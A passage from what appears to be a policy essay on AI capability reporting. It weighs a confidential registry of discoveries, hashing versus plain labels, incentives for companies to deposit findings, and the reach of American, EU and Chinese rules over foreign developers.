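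The registry would provide the missing discovery dates. If Anthropic and OpenAI had both deposited their 3-SAT results, outsiders would eventually know which company found its proof first, and by how long. With enough such pairs, researchers could estimate how quickly rivals rediscover each other's findings. They need that rate to calculate how long a new finding is likely to stay exclusive.

A registrar who could read the entries could also warn defenders immediately. If a second company deposited the hospital attack method in April, the registrar would know that the capability had spread, even though neither company had announced it.

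But a collection of every leading company's secrets would be an obvious target for spies. The companies could keep the text and deposit only a hash, a short string that can later be used to prove what the text contained. That would protect the secrets, but the registrar could no longer tell whether two entries described the same finding, because descriptions in different words have different hashes. A plain label such as "attacks on medical software" would help the registrar find possible matches and ask both companies about them. A thief would learn something from the label, but much less than from the full method.

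It is also unclear why companies would take part. Journals make structural biologists deposit their work, but AI companies often don't need to publish in a journal. A registry could offer them proof that they found something first, which might be enough to make them deposit a mathematical result. But a company that never intends to publish a training method would not want it eventually disclosed, so the law would probably have to require a deposit. Even then, a company could avoid depositing a finding by deciding it was not important enough. A good first trial would be limited to mathematics and software flaws, where companies already want credit for being first and a leaked entry would do little harm.

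### Developers abroad

American rules don't bind a company in China that does no business in the United States. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that put models on the European market, but not to a model that its maker uses only in its home country. Chinese companies have to register many public AI services with their government before launch, so Chinese officials may get early notice of capabilities that American and European officials learn about from the public announcement.

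American companies sometimes argue that reporting rules help foreign competitors by slowing down the companies that obey them. How much a rule slows a company down depends on what it requires. A short confidential report needn't delay any research, but a compulsory 30-day review before release could cost a company a month's sales. Reporting also helps without foreign companies' cooperation, because if American companies are ahead, an early report from one of them gives defenders time to prepare before a foreign developer catches up.

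If a foreign company develops a capability first and publishes the model's weights, American reporting rules will provide no warning. Governments could try to agree to notify each other about the most dangerous capabilities, but each would have reason to withhold any that its own agencies wanted to use.
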